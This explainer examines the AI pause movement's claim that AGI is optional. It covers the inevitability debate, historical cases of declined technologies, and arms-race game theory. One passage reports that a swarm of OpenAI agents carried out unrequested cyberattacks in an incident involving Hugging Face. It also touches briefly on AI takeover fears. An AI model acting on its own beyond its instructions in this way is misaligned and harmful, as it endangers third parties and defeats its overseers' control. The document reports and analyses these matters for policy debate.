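# "We can just not build it": the pause movement's claim that AGI is optional

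## What does "we can just not build it" claim, and who says it?

"We can just not build it" is shorthand for the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches capable humans at nearly all mental work, is optional. People who want governments to halt the most advanced AI development make this argument in various wordings. To build AGI, companies have to hire engineers, buy hardware and keep going for years, and governments have to let them. Either could decide otherwise. The argument has been common since 2023, though its roots go back at least to 2000.

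"We can just not build it" answers the inevitability claim, the view that AGI will arrive whatever any person, company or government decides. Opponents of this view often quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told the New York Times in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." He was paraphrasing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. The newspaper published the remark in a profile, Metz's *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be* (2023). Altman also compared his company to the Manhattan Project in that interview, according to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023). The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), treats Altman's line as a Silicon Valley mantra. He also cites a stronger version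 of the claim from the "effective accelerationists", a pro-technology movement. In their manifesto, they tie AGI to the second law of thermodynamics and write that the engine of progress "cannot be stopped".

Altman may have since changed his mind. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), in September 2026 he co-signed an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, that called on the leading laboratories to deliberately slow the improvement of their models. The 2019 remark is better evidence of an attitude in the industry than of what Altman now thinks.

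### The terms

Definitions of AGI are "all over the map" (Lindsay, 2025, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*). Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, sets a high bar, requiring AI to match the smartest humans in essentially all domains, pursue goals for more than a month, run at least five times faster than people, be easy to copy and cost less than human labour. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, goes further, describing "full" AGI as a new species of intelligence more capable than humans. At the other extreme, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly equates AGI with AI that can earn $100 billion in profits, a figure that AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites with some scorn.

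Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A pause is a stop to the development of more capable frontier AI until stated conditions are met, and a ban is a legal prohibition with no set end date. Campaigners do not distinguish between a pause and a ban. The *FAQ* of PauseAI, the best-known protest group, calls for a "ban", but it would lift once developers can prove their systems safe and the public has democratic control of them, so it is a pause by these definitions.

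### Three claims in one sentence

People who argue about the slogan often have different claims in mind. It can mean that no law of nature forces anyone to build AGI, that humanity could collectively choose not to build it, or that a single company or country can prevent AGI by declining to build it.

It is easy to accept that nothing in nature forces people to build AGI. Lovely offers a counterexample to Altman's line. The computing power to train GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, but nobody had used it that way because nobody knew it was worth doing. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) adds that "inevitable" tells us very little without a date, because almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity. The useful question is whether AGI is inevitable within a stated number of years. Lovely similarly concedes that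 he cannot rule out people building AGI at some point in the coming millennia, but he thinks it matters a great deal whether they do so in five years, 20 or 100.

None of this helps a campaigner much, because people may be very likely to do something even when no law of nature forces them to. Nearly all shopkeepers raise prices in a shortage, for example, and the same could be true of building AGI.

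The main dispute is over whether collective restraint is feasible. Aguirre argues in *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, that hard global limits would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted in Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), expected that regulation to slow AGI research would fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Sharpe sides with the campaigners but is bleak about the obstacles. He writes that firms fear their competitors, investors see trillions of dollars, armed forces fear the other side's army, and many people regard questioning AGI as questioning progress itself. Everyone might privately think the race is madness, he writes, while nobody wants to be the one urging caution.

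The claim that we could choose not to build AGI can be true even if we are unlikely to make that choice, so campaigners and critics can both be right. Campaigners tend to offer evidence that restraint is possible, such as valuable technologies that countries turned down, while critics tend to offer reasons why it is unlikely, such as rivals who would cheat.

One company's or country's refusal to build AGI would prevent it only if nobody else were able and willing to continue, or if the refusal persuaded the others to stop. The explainer for newcomers *Why don't we just not build AGI if it's so dangerous?* points out that safety requires that no one ever builds "unaligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals differ from what people want. Campaigners mostly accept this, and PauseAI primarily asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

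In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause, objected to campaigners who put their main effort into a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and should ideally tell the rest to stop as well. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a more careful plan in which one leading laboratory announces that it has halted its work on more capable models, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. Irving intends the pause to bring in the others, and does not expect one laboratory's absence to prevent AGI.

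Critics who answer the slogan with "then China will build it" have a good reply to the idea that one country's abstention is enough, but they haven't addressed the idea that China might abstain too. Campaigners who show that people create technology have answered the argument that thermodynamics makes AGI inevitable, but little else.

### "Just" and "we"

The word "just" makes not building AGI sound easy, but the slogan's more careful users say it isn't. Sharpe, whose title comes closest to the slogan, calls it an "obvious (though not easy)" solution. He admits that he has no method for keeping enough actors off the dangerous path, and leaves that "as an exercise for the reader". He considers an immediate pause on all frontier AI infeasible at the moment and "not quite warranted just yet", and would rather countries agree now on the warning signs that would trigger one.

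A better defence of the word "just" is that not building AGI can seem modest compared with trying to build it safely. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, described a community that had worked for a decade and a half on designing a perfectly good superhuman AI, yet dismissed stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace thought this applied two standards of ambition. Slowing AI down is plainly hard, but she found it far from obvious that it is much harder than building a safe version of a world-conquering machine before anyone else builds an unsafe one. Her first guess on whether to try was "probably", and she wanted a good deal more thinking before anyone rejected the idea.

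Grace also described a longstanding irritation with the word "we". She observed that when people say "we" cannot slow down because the other side would win, they are usually strategising on behalf of the United States, the AI safety community, or themselves and their readers. These are small parts of humanity, and others may have good options even if they do not. Suppose, she argued, that the US would gladly pass laws against AI risk and holds back only because China would race ahead. China would then be in an excellent position, since it could propose a mutual slowdown and the US would accept. The example depends on the US meaning what it says, which is a large assumption, but it shows how much of the pessimism comes from considering only one party's options.

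Other writers mean different things by "we". Sharpe lists tasks for "various scopes of 'we'", from a treaty between governments down to an individual writing to a senator. Lovely means a public acting through its government. He argues that governments are not profit maximisers and care about employment and social stability as well as growth. He adds that the few times pollsters asked Americans whether they wanted superhuman AI, large majorities said no.

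### A family of phrases

The slogan has no known author and is one of several similar phrases. Sharpe's experience is typical. While finishing his post, he found a series of posts from several years earlier with much the same message.

The oldest prominent argument like this one came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He argued in Wired (2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were uniquely dangerous because their products might copy themselves. He considered fleeing into space and building defensive shields, rejected both, and was left with what he named "relinquishment": limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His "we" was all of humanity, and he wrote that the future would be much less dangerous "if we could agree, as a species" on what we wanted. That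 October the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a rebuttal, *Promise and Peril* (2000), which called the developments inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Both sides of the present argument were therefore in print before the end of 2000. Joy asked for more than PauseAI does, because he wanted to put whole areas of knowledge off limits, whereas PauseAI wants to stop only the largest general-purpose systems and would leave almost all existing AI legal.

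Grace's essay appeared on 22 December 2022 under the line "Averting doom by not building the doom machine". The idea reached the newspapers in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew more than 2,000 signatures. Less than a week later, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that laboratories should "shut it all down". PauseAI, founded by Joep Meindertsma, announced its first protest in May 2023, outside OpenAI. The group writes on its website that "AGI is not inevitable."

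Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, joined the movement after the open letter and came to lead its American branch. About 25 people attended her first protest, at a Meta building in San Francisco. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she used nearly the same words as the slogan, saying that if decades of research gave no assurance of safety, perhaps people would "try to just not build this kind of technology".

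The wording spread in 2025. Aguirre called the inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". Sharpe's post followed in May, and in July Lovely ended his Guardian essay with "We can choose otherwise." More such appeals came in September 2026, after AI company employees had resigned or otherwise raised the alarm. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, written for the news site Zeteo, Soares (2026) asked of the worried companies, "why not just stop?" Eight days later, Time published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI.

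### What "it" is, and for how long

These people do not all want to leave the same thing unbuilt, or for the same length of time.

| Who | What not to build | Until when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| PauseAI | More powerful general AI | Proof of safety, plus democratic control |
| Elmore, early 2024 | Models that take far more resources to train than those of the day | Safety, which may never come |
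| Aguirre, 2025 | AGI and superintelligence | Strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue |
| Sharpe, May 2025 | AGI | Far more confidence that it is safe |
| Borretti, August 2026 | Superintelligence | No end date |

"It" has increasingly come to mean superintelligence, as in Miotti's title. AI progress explains much of the change. Frontier models passed the 2023 open letter's threshold long ago, and in 2025 Aguirre wrote that existing systems performed as well as many humans at a broad range of intellectual tasks. As commercial products approach the looser definitions of AGI, a proposal not to build AGI sounds odder, whereas superintelligence clearly hasn't been built yet. A proposal not to build superintelligence is also easier to defend, since nobody has to give up a product they already use. But it accepts much of the development that the 2023 letter was meant to stop.

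The people most alarmed about AI do not always want the longest ban. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, expects superhuman AI made with anything like current techniques to kill everyone. Yet he has also called aligned superintelligence "our best bet" for turning the resources of the universe into flourishing, in a passage that Borretti quotes and disputes. Borretti wants superintelligence never built. He thinks even an obedient one would lead to ruin, because humans with no economic use would have no power, and no law or institution could protect them for long. Elmore's position is between theirs. She would drop her campaign if someone solved safety, and would accept a permanent stop if nobody could.

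Some opponents agree that people can decline to build AGI, but they think people shouldn't, and the possibility alarms them. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that a pause would end and that might never return. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

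### Rejecting inevitability without fearing extinction

Other critics attack the inevitability claim because of who gains from it. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, writes in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* of a "manufacture of inevitability". He describes a loop in which executives predict AGI soon, investors fund it because it seems near, researchers follow the money, governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies, and the resources that the prediction attracted then strengthen it. Once people accept that AGI is coming, O'Sullivan argues, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a small group of technologists decides for everybody. His remedies address present issues: algorithmic management of warehouse workers, surveillance, the treatment of content moderators, and energy use. The AI Now Institute, a research group that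 studies the industry's power, likewise finds that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse not to act on systems already in use.

AI Now also relies on a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is weak evidence about 2026, but the argument about power does not depend on it.

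These critics are awkward allies for the pause movement. AI Now argues that the people who warn most loudly of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, by making flawed products look all-powerful and by feeding the idea of an arms race with China. PauseAI points out that scientists and activists were warning of extinction from the early 2000s, and that most of the companies acknowledged the danger only in May 2023, when doing so had become hard to avoid. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that the companies invented the fear to sell their products, but it doesn't answer AI Now's complaint, which is about the effect of the warnings, regardless of who gave them first.

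## Have people ever declined to build a valuable technology?

People have turned down valuable technologies many times, though few of the examples look much like AI. Campaigners cite them as proof that technological restraint is possible, meaning a decision not to develop or use a technology that seemed feasible and valuable. Joy cited nuclear and biological arms control as early as 2000. Grace's list in *We can prevent progress* includes fracking, gene drives, human cloning and "huge amounts of medical research". Such lists mix four different things.

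| What happened | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Never built | Human clones; a 10-gigaton nuclear bomb |
| Delayed | Strep A vaccines; geoengineering |
| Built and then banned | Chemical weapons; weather modification in war |
| Allowed but limited | Nuclear power; genetically modified crops |

Only technologies that people delayed or never built are direct precedents for "not building" AGI. States that ban chemical weapons are giving up something they already have and understand, but anyone who thinks the first AGI could kill everyone cannot wait until it exists to ban it. A country that limits nuclear power still has reactors. Whether a technology counts as "never built" or "delayed" also depends on the date, because the birth of one cloned human would move human cloning from the first category to the second.

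### Two surveys

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, made the broadest search for such technologies. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, often when their contemporaries thought them inevitable. His full list held about 160 candidate cases, though he warned that many needed much more analysis. Several are weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, some 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. The US also gave up a cruise missile powered by a nuclear ramjet, which Maas lists among the projects it dropped because of risks and treaty commitments.

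By one count, governments undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The bomb worked and was valuable, so this is good evidence that governments can turn down a powerful weapon. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes the abandonments to political pressure more than law, and to the difficulty of obtaining the materials.

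But nine countries have the bomb. Every country that abstains from nuclear weapons makes the world somewhat safer, but one builder would be enough to produce the AGI that campaigners fear, so for their purposes it matters less how many countries declined than that some did not. The American Baruch Plan of 1946, an early attempt to keep every country from having the bomb, failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons scholars have drawn from this history, reports that most treat the plan as a caution. It also reports a more hopeful lesson, that a disruptive technology can briefly make radical proposals politically viable.

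AI Impacts, Grace's research group, set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looked for cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases, and his colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023).

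One such technology is geoengineering, for example spraying aerosols into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Korzekwa estimates the benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activist groups held it back by opposing even small experiments. Their opposition partly sustains itself, because they object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, and nobody can show that without experiments. But the taboo was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

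Governments and regulators restrained nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times more expensive to build. In some countries, this caution has led to tens of billions of dollars in costs and thousands of deaths a year. This is a case of limiting a technology rather than declining to build it, but Korzekwa found that the limits also slowed development. Builders normally find cheaper methods as they build more, but from about 1970, regulation and public opposition led to fewer plants and fewer small design experiments. Nuclear power therefore stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build it.

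The third case is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics committees rarely allow them, and the first one for a covid vaccine came after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Korzekwa's explanation is that people blame regulators when something they approve goes wrong and give them little credit when it goes well. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before the West, but AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that these vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West. Relaxing the rules therefore gained the two countries less than one might expect.

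Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. Earlier vaccines would have benefited the public enormously, but perhaps not Pfizer or Moderna. Cleaner air from nuclear power is worth a great deal, but companies can't charge for it. The incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and a company that gives up a benefit it couldn't have collected hasn't resisted much temptation. Some of the gains would have been private, however, since drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials and would have liked to spend less.

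### Cloning, gene editing and germ warfare

Human reproductive cloning is the closest the whole world has come to declining a technology. After researchers in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research, and many people said this was futile. Dave Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* collected their predictions from old issues of Wired in 2024. The physicist Richard Seed wrote in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." A 2001 cover story promised a human clone within 12 months. Nobody has ever verified the birth of a cloned human.

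The law behind this is patchier than campaigners sometimes suggest. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. At the United Nations, governments agreed to oppose cloning babies but disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and they could not reach a binding treaty. They settled for a declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, according to its official voting record. The *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* calls on members to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, which leaves each government to decide how much that covers.

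A later report from the United Nations University found that about 50 countries had outlawed human cloning and 140 had not, according to BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*. The United States had no national ban. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* quoted Brendan Tobin, who co-wrote the report, as saying that without a worldwide ban it was "just a matter of time" before clones were living among us. His prediction has not come true so far, and nobody has cloned a human even in the countries with no law against it.

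Karpf thinks the predictions of human cloning failed because they assumed a lone genius could do it. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, and a university team trying the same with humans would have had to deceive its ethics board for years and work without public money, while every member risked dismissal. His account suggests that ordinary institutions can hold back a technology that needs laboratories, staff and funding, even where no law forbids it.

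He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, broke the related norm against editing the genes of future children. He edited human embryos, and three babies were born. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Grace emphasizes this norm because countries that engineered their children might become more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, and they never needed an explicit agreement. China punished a scientist who had put it ahead, but only after the births, and the research has since advanced. The blog post *Engineering babies* (2026) quotes a New York Times headline from June 2026, "In a First, Scientists Precisely Edit Human Embryo Genes".

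Biologists have also paused their own work. In 1974 a group of researchers published an open letter asking colleagues to pause potentially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists then met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under strict conditions. Nautilus' *Will humans be able to control computers that are smarter than us* lists some, including airlocks and microbes weakened to die outside the laboratory. The conditions informed the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health. This case is the closest to the pause that campaigners want, but it was short and applied to a small profession with few products to sell.

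The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst precedent for campaigners. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly continued its own work. Korzekwa considers the Soviet programme the best example of a government secretly doing what most people think is unethical. Sandberg points out that the convention, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, has no enforcement body, though he thinks the taboo has still slowed the spread of germ weapons. Soviet generals wanted these weapons, but Sandberg believes the restrictions on cloning, which no army wanted, succeeded "simply because the demand for the technology is very low".

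### Were the technologies any good?

Low demand is part of a wider objection that people decline technologies only when they are unworkable or useless. Some of the precedents fit that description. Morrison (2025), writing in UnHerd, cites London's first electric cabs, which disappeared within two years and did not return until 2019. By his own account, they were expensive, broke down often and were slower than horses. Weather modification is also a weak example. Sandberg describes the cloud seeding of the Vietnam War as limited and unreliable, so the states that renounced it in 1977 gave up very little.

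Maas replies that the historical record underrepresents restraint. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while unbuilt projects get little mention or leave no public trace. When an unbuilt project is recorded, later readers tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas thinks they are often wrong about the cause. He attributes some decisions to political instability, infighting between institutions or diplomatic haggling, and "a few" to real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

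The under-recording is plausible, and it affects AI as well. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why developers abandon AI systems, notes that systems dropped before release have received little research attention. But we can't infer from missing records what the missing cases were like, and many projects were presumably forgotten because they were bad. Some famous examples are also weaker than they first appear. Sandberg finds little evidence for the comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing that is often cited in these discussions. And if only a few of Maas's cases came from concern about risk, then the motive campaigners are counting on has been rare.

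Even so, the objection doesn't hold in general. Nuclear reactors and challenge trials both work, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. Grace adds that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a narrower claim that is harder to answer: people cannot forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming competitive advantage. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas, but that nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. They accept human cloning as "a genuine counterexample", but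 note that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, calls this position unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that any technology people declined was unimportant. He is right that it makes a poor law of history. But there is still a gap in the campaigners' argument, because neither survey offers a clear case in which every capable country gave up a technology that promised large, quick gains to whoever built it.

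### How AI compares

Five features help to explain why restraint held in some cases and not in others. The ratings are approximate.

| Technology | Private profit | Profit at intermediate stages | Military value | Visibility | Could one violation be catastrophic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human cloning | Low | Low | Low | Low | No |
| Geoengineering | Low | Low | Low | High once deployed | Possibly |
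| Nuclear power | Medium | Medium | Indirect | High | Regionally |
| Nuclear weapons | Low | Low | Very high | Fairly high | Possibly |
| Biological weapons | Low | Low | Disputed | Low | Possibly |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | High | Mixed | Possibly |

The biggest difference between AI and the other cases is profit. In 2023 Korzekwa expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. He also noted that the sums at stake in his three cases were large compared with the roughly $100 billion a year then going into AI. Spending on AI has since grown several times over, so the comparison is now less reassuring.

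Profit at intermediate stages may matter even more. Maas found that restraint was easier when a project was far from completion, its payoff was uncertain and it produced nothing to sell along the way. A half-size version of Teller's bomb would have earned no money, whereas AI companies sell each model they build on the way to AGI, and the income helps pay for the next one. Maas also lists control by a single institution and public aversion as helpful conditions, and he judged in 2022 that they were absent or weak in the case of AI.

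Countries can forgo a technology that has military value, as the abandoned nuclear programmes show, but that value can limit how long they do so. Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the example of Japan in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went without firearms for roughly 200 years. The policy collapsed in 1853, when Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon. Two centuries would be long enough for most people who want a pause in AI, but Japan was an island that stronger powers had left alone. The example does not show whether rivals in AI have reason to race.

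AI training is easier to see than a secret germ laboratory but harder to identify than a nuclear reactor. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single authority makes the decision. Training frontier AI currently takes large and expensive data centres, but many people want the results and no single authority is in charge. Korzekwa adds that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. Finished software is even harder to contain. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and Barnett and colleagues note that the effort collapsed within five years as the programs spread over the internet.

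How well a ban must work depends on how much harm a single violation could do. Sandberg writes that "none of the bans" he reviewed "have been watertight". That is tolerable for most technologies. He Jiankui's experiment seriously wronged three children but did not endanger humanity. Two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one, so halving their number achieves something. But Korzekwa warns that if a single AI system could endanger everyone, matching the success of nuclear regulation "still will not be adequate". People who doubt that AI could do such harm can accept a less effective ban, but they also have less reason to want a ban at all.

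Frontier AI is already widely used, whereas most of the technologies that people never built had no users. Korzekwa observed in 2023 that a taboo can stop a young field of research, as it did with geoengineering, but that many people had already staked their careers on AI. Campaigners can answer that a pause would leave today's models running. A commenter on Grace's *We can prevent progress* distinguishes forgoing future gains, which societies have often accepted, from damaging the existing economy, which they have accepted less often. AI Impacts likewise considers it much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop an existing one from spreading. But a pause would also do some immediate economic damage, because investors who have paid for data centres to train the next models would lose money. The governments that banned human cloning faced hardly anyone in that position.

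## If one company or country stops, will others build it anyway?

The most common reply to "we can just not build it" is that somebody else will. Amodei made the fullest recent version of this argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He was writing about "powerful AI", which he sets above the usual bar for AGI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies. He thinks the recipe is so simple that humanity was probably bound to build such systems from the moment it invented the transistor. He argues that if one company refuses, others will build them "nearly as fast", and that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He could not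 see how anyone would persuade those states to stop, given the value of the technology and the lack of any real means of enforcement.

He also thinks that coming second could be disastrous. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so a leader's advantage might grow until nobody could catch up. A war between a country with powerful AI and one without it would then be something like "a war between humans and mice", and he is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter the stronger side. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China has strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

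The same essay allows for more restraint than its bluntest sentences suggest. Even if the recipe is simple, it requires advanced chips, which Amodei calls the biggest bottleneck. He proposes denying them to China and using the few years gained to build more carefully. He also sees some chance of a global agreement on AI and biological weapons, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". The same reasoning would apply to losing control of AI if dictators feared that as much. He criticises people who predict an AI takeover for treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof, but his forecast that rivals could never be persuaded to stop is also an argument from incentives.

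In January, Amodei did not see how to convince authoritarian states to stop, but his position shifted during the year. In September, he called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Then on 6 December he opposed a pause by the United States alone but said that a global one was worth attempting, though he put the chance of China joining at "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He considered a slowdown more realistic, with democracies constraining China through export controls and China limiting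 its own AI because it threatens the Party.

### Is it really an arms race?

An arms race is a contest in which each side does better by building, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither built. Grace used simple games to test whether AI fits that description. In the simplest one, a player who builds loses 1 unit, but takes 10 from the other player if the other doesn't build. Building is therefore always the better choice for each player, but if both build, each ends up 1 unit worse off than if neither had.

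She then added a risk of catastrophe. If anyone builds, there is a probability p that everyone loses 10. Otherwise, the payoffs are the same as in the original game. A lone builder gives up 1 to build, then gains 10 if there is no catastrophe or loses 10 if there is, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20p. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the catastrophe.

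| Who builds | Your expected payoff | At p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only you | 9 − 20p | −1 |
| Only your rival | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 − 10p | −6 |

Grace worked through the case of p = 0.5, where each player does best by copying the other. This is a coordination game, in which "both build" and "neither builds" can each be stable. Under her payoffs, a player whose rival abstains does better by building only if 9 − 20p is above zero, which requires p to be below 0.45. A player whose rival builds does better by building too if −1 − 10p is above −10, which requires p to be below 0.9. So when p is below 0.45, the players are in an arms race, and each does better by building whatever the other does. Between 0.45 and 0.9 each should match the other, and above 0.9 each should abstain whatever the other does.

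In the middle range, a player also has to guess what the other will do. By the same arithmetic, at p = 0.5 a player should abstain only if it is at least 80 percent confident that its rival will too. At p = 0.6, 50 percent confidence is enough. Mutual restraint can therefore fail even when it is the best outcome for both sides, because neither trusts the other enough.

The players may also disagree about p. Suppose one country puts the danger at 0.2 and its rival puts it at 0.7. The confident country will build whatever its rival does. The worried one would much prefer that nobody built, but if it expects the other to build, it will too, because joining in gives it −8 and staying out gives it −10. The same happens if the first country isn't confident but the second believes it is. Much of the dispute over racing is therefore about how dangerous AI is and what each side thinks the other believes.

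Grace says she made up the numbers in her game. She made losing to a rival as bad as the catastrophe, and that choice matters a great deal. Anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than Chinese dominance should change it. If the catastrophe is scored as a loss of 100 and everything else stays the same, building when a rival abstains is worthwhile only if p is below about 0.08. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10 percent, close to this new threshold. But the upper threshold, which applies when the rival is building, stays at 0.9, because the danger then exists whether or not you join in. Taking extinction more seriously therefore strengthens the case for stopping together but hardly affects the case for stopping alone.

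That last result assumes that a second builder adds no danger. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace listed this among the things that could change the game, along with how much going slower improves safety. She compared AI to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully. If every extra runner makes the ice more likely to break, joining in is a worse idea than the table suggests.

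The game also allows only building or not building, whereas real developers can put some of their effort into safety. Grace modelled this in a separate spreadsheet. In one of her examples, unsafe AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into building AGI first, and half of your safety work also protects the rival's system. Your best strategy in this example is to put everything into safety and accept that you will certainly lose, because losing to a rival whose system is halfway to safe is better than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace doubts that these models are very good, and the answer depends on the inputs, such as whether the rival uses your safety research.

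The simple game also leaves out repeated play, in which a player can respond to cheating by resuming work, and talks, in which rivals can make commitments and check them. Both should make restraint easier, though it gets harder as the number of players grows. If five rivals are each 95 percent likely to abstain, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is only 77 percent.

### "A less careful company will lead"

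The race reply is right that one company's exit would not stop the others. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was a substantial sacrifice. The day before he announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI improving itself, the process Amodei wants to slow.

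It is less clear that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Amodei argues that it is, because of what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are commercially viable and competition for staff makes others copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies soon become interested in the practices. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the better practices don't justify this if even the best are inadequate.

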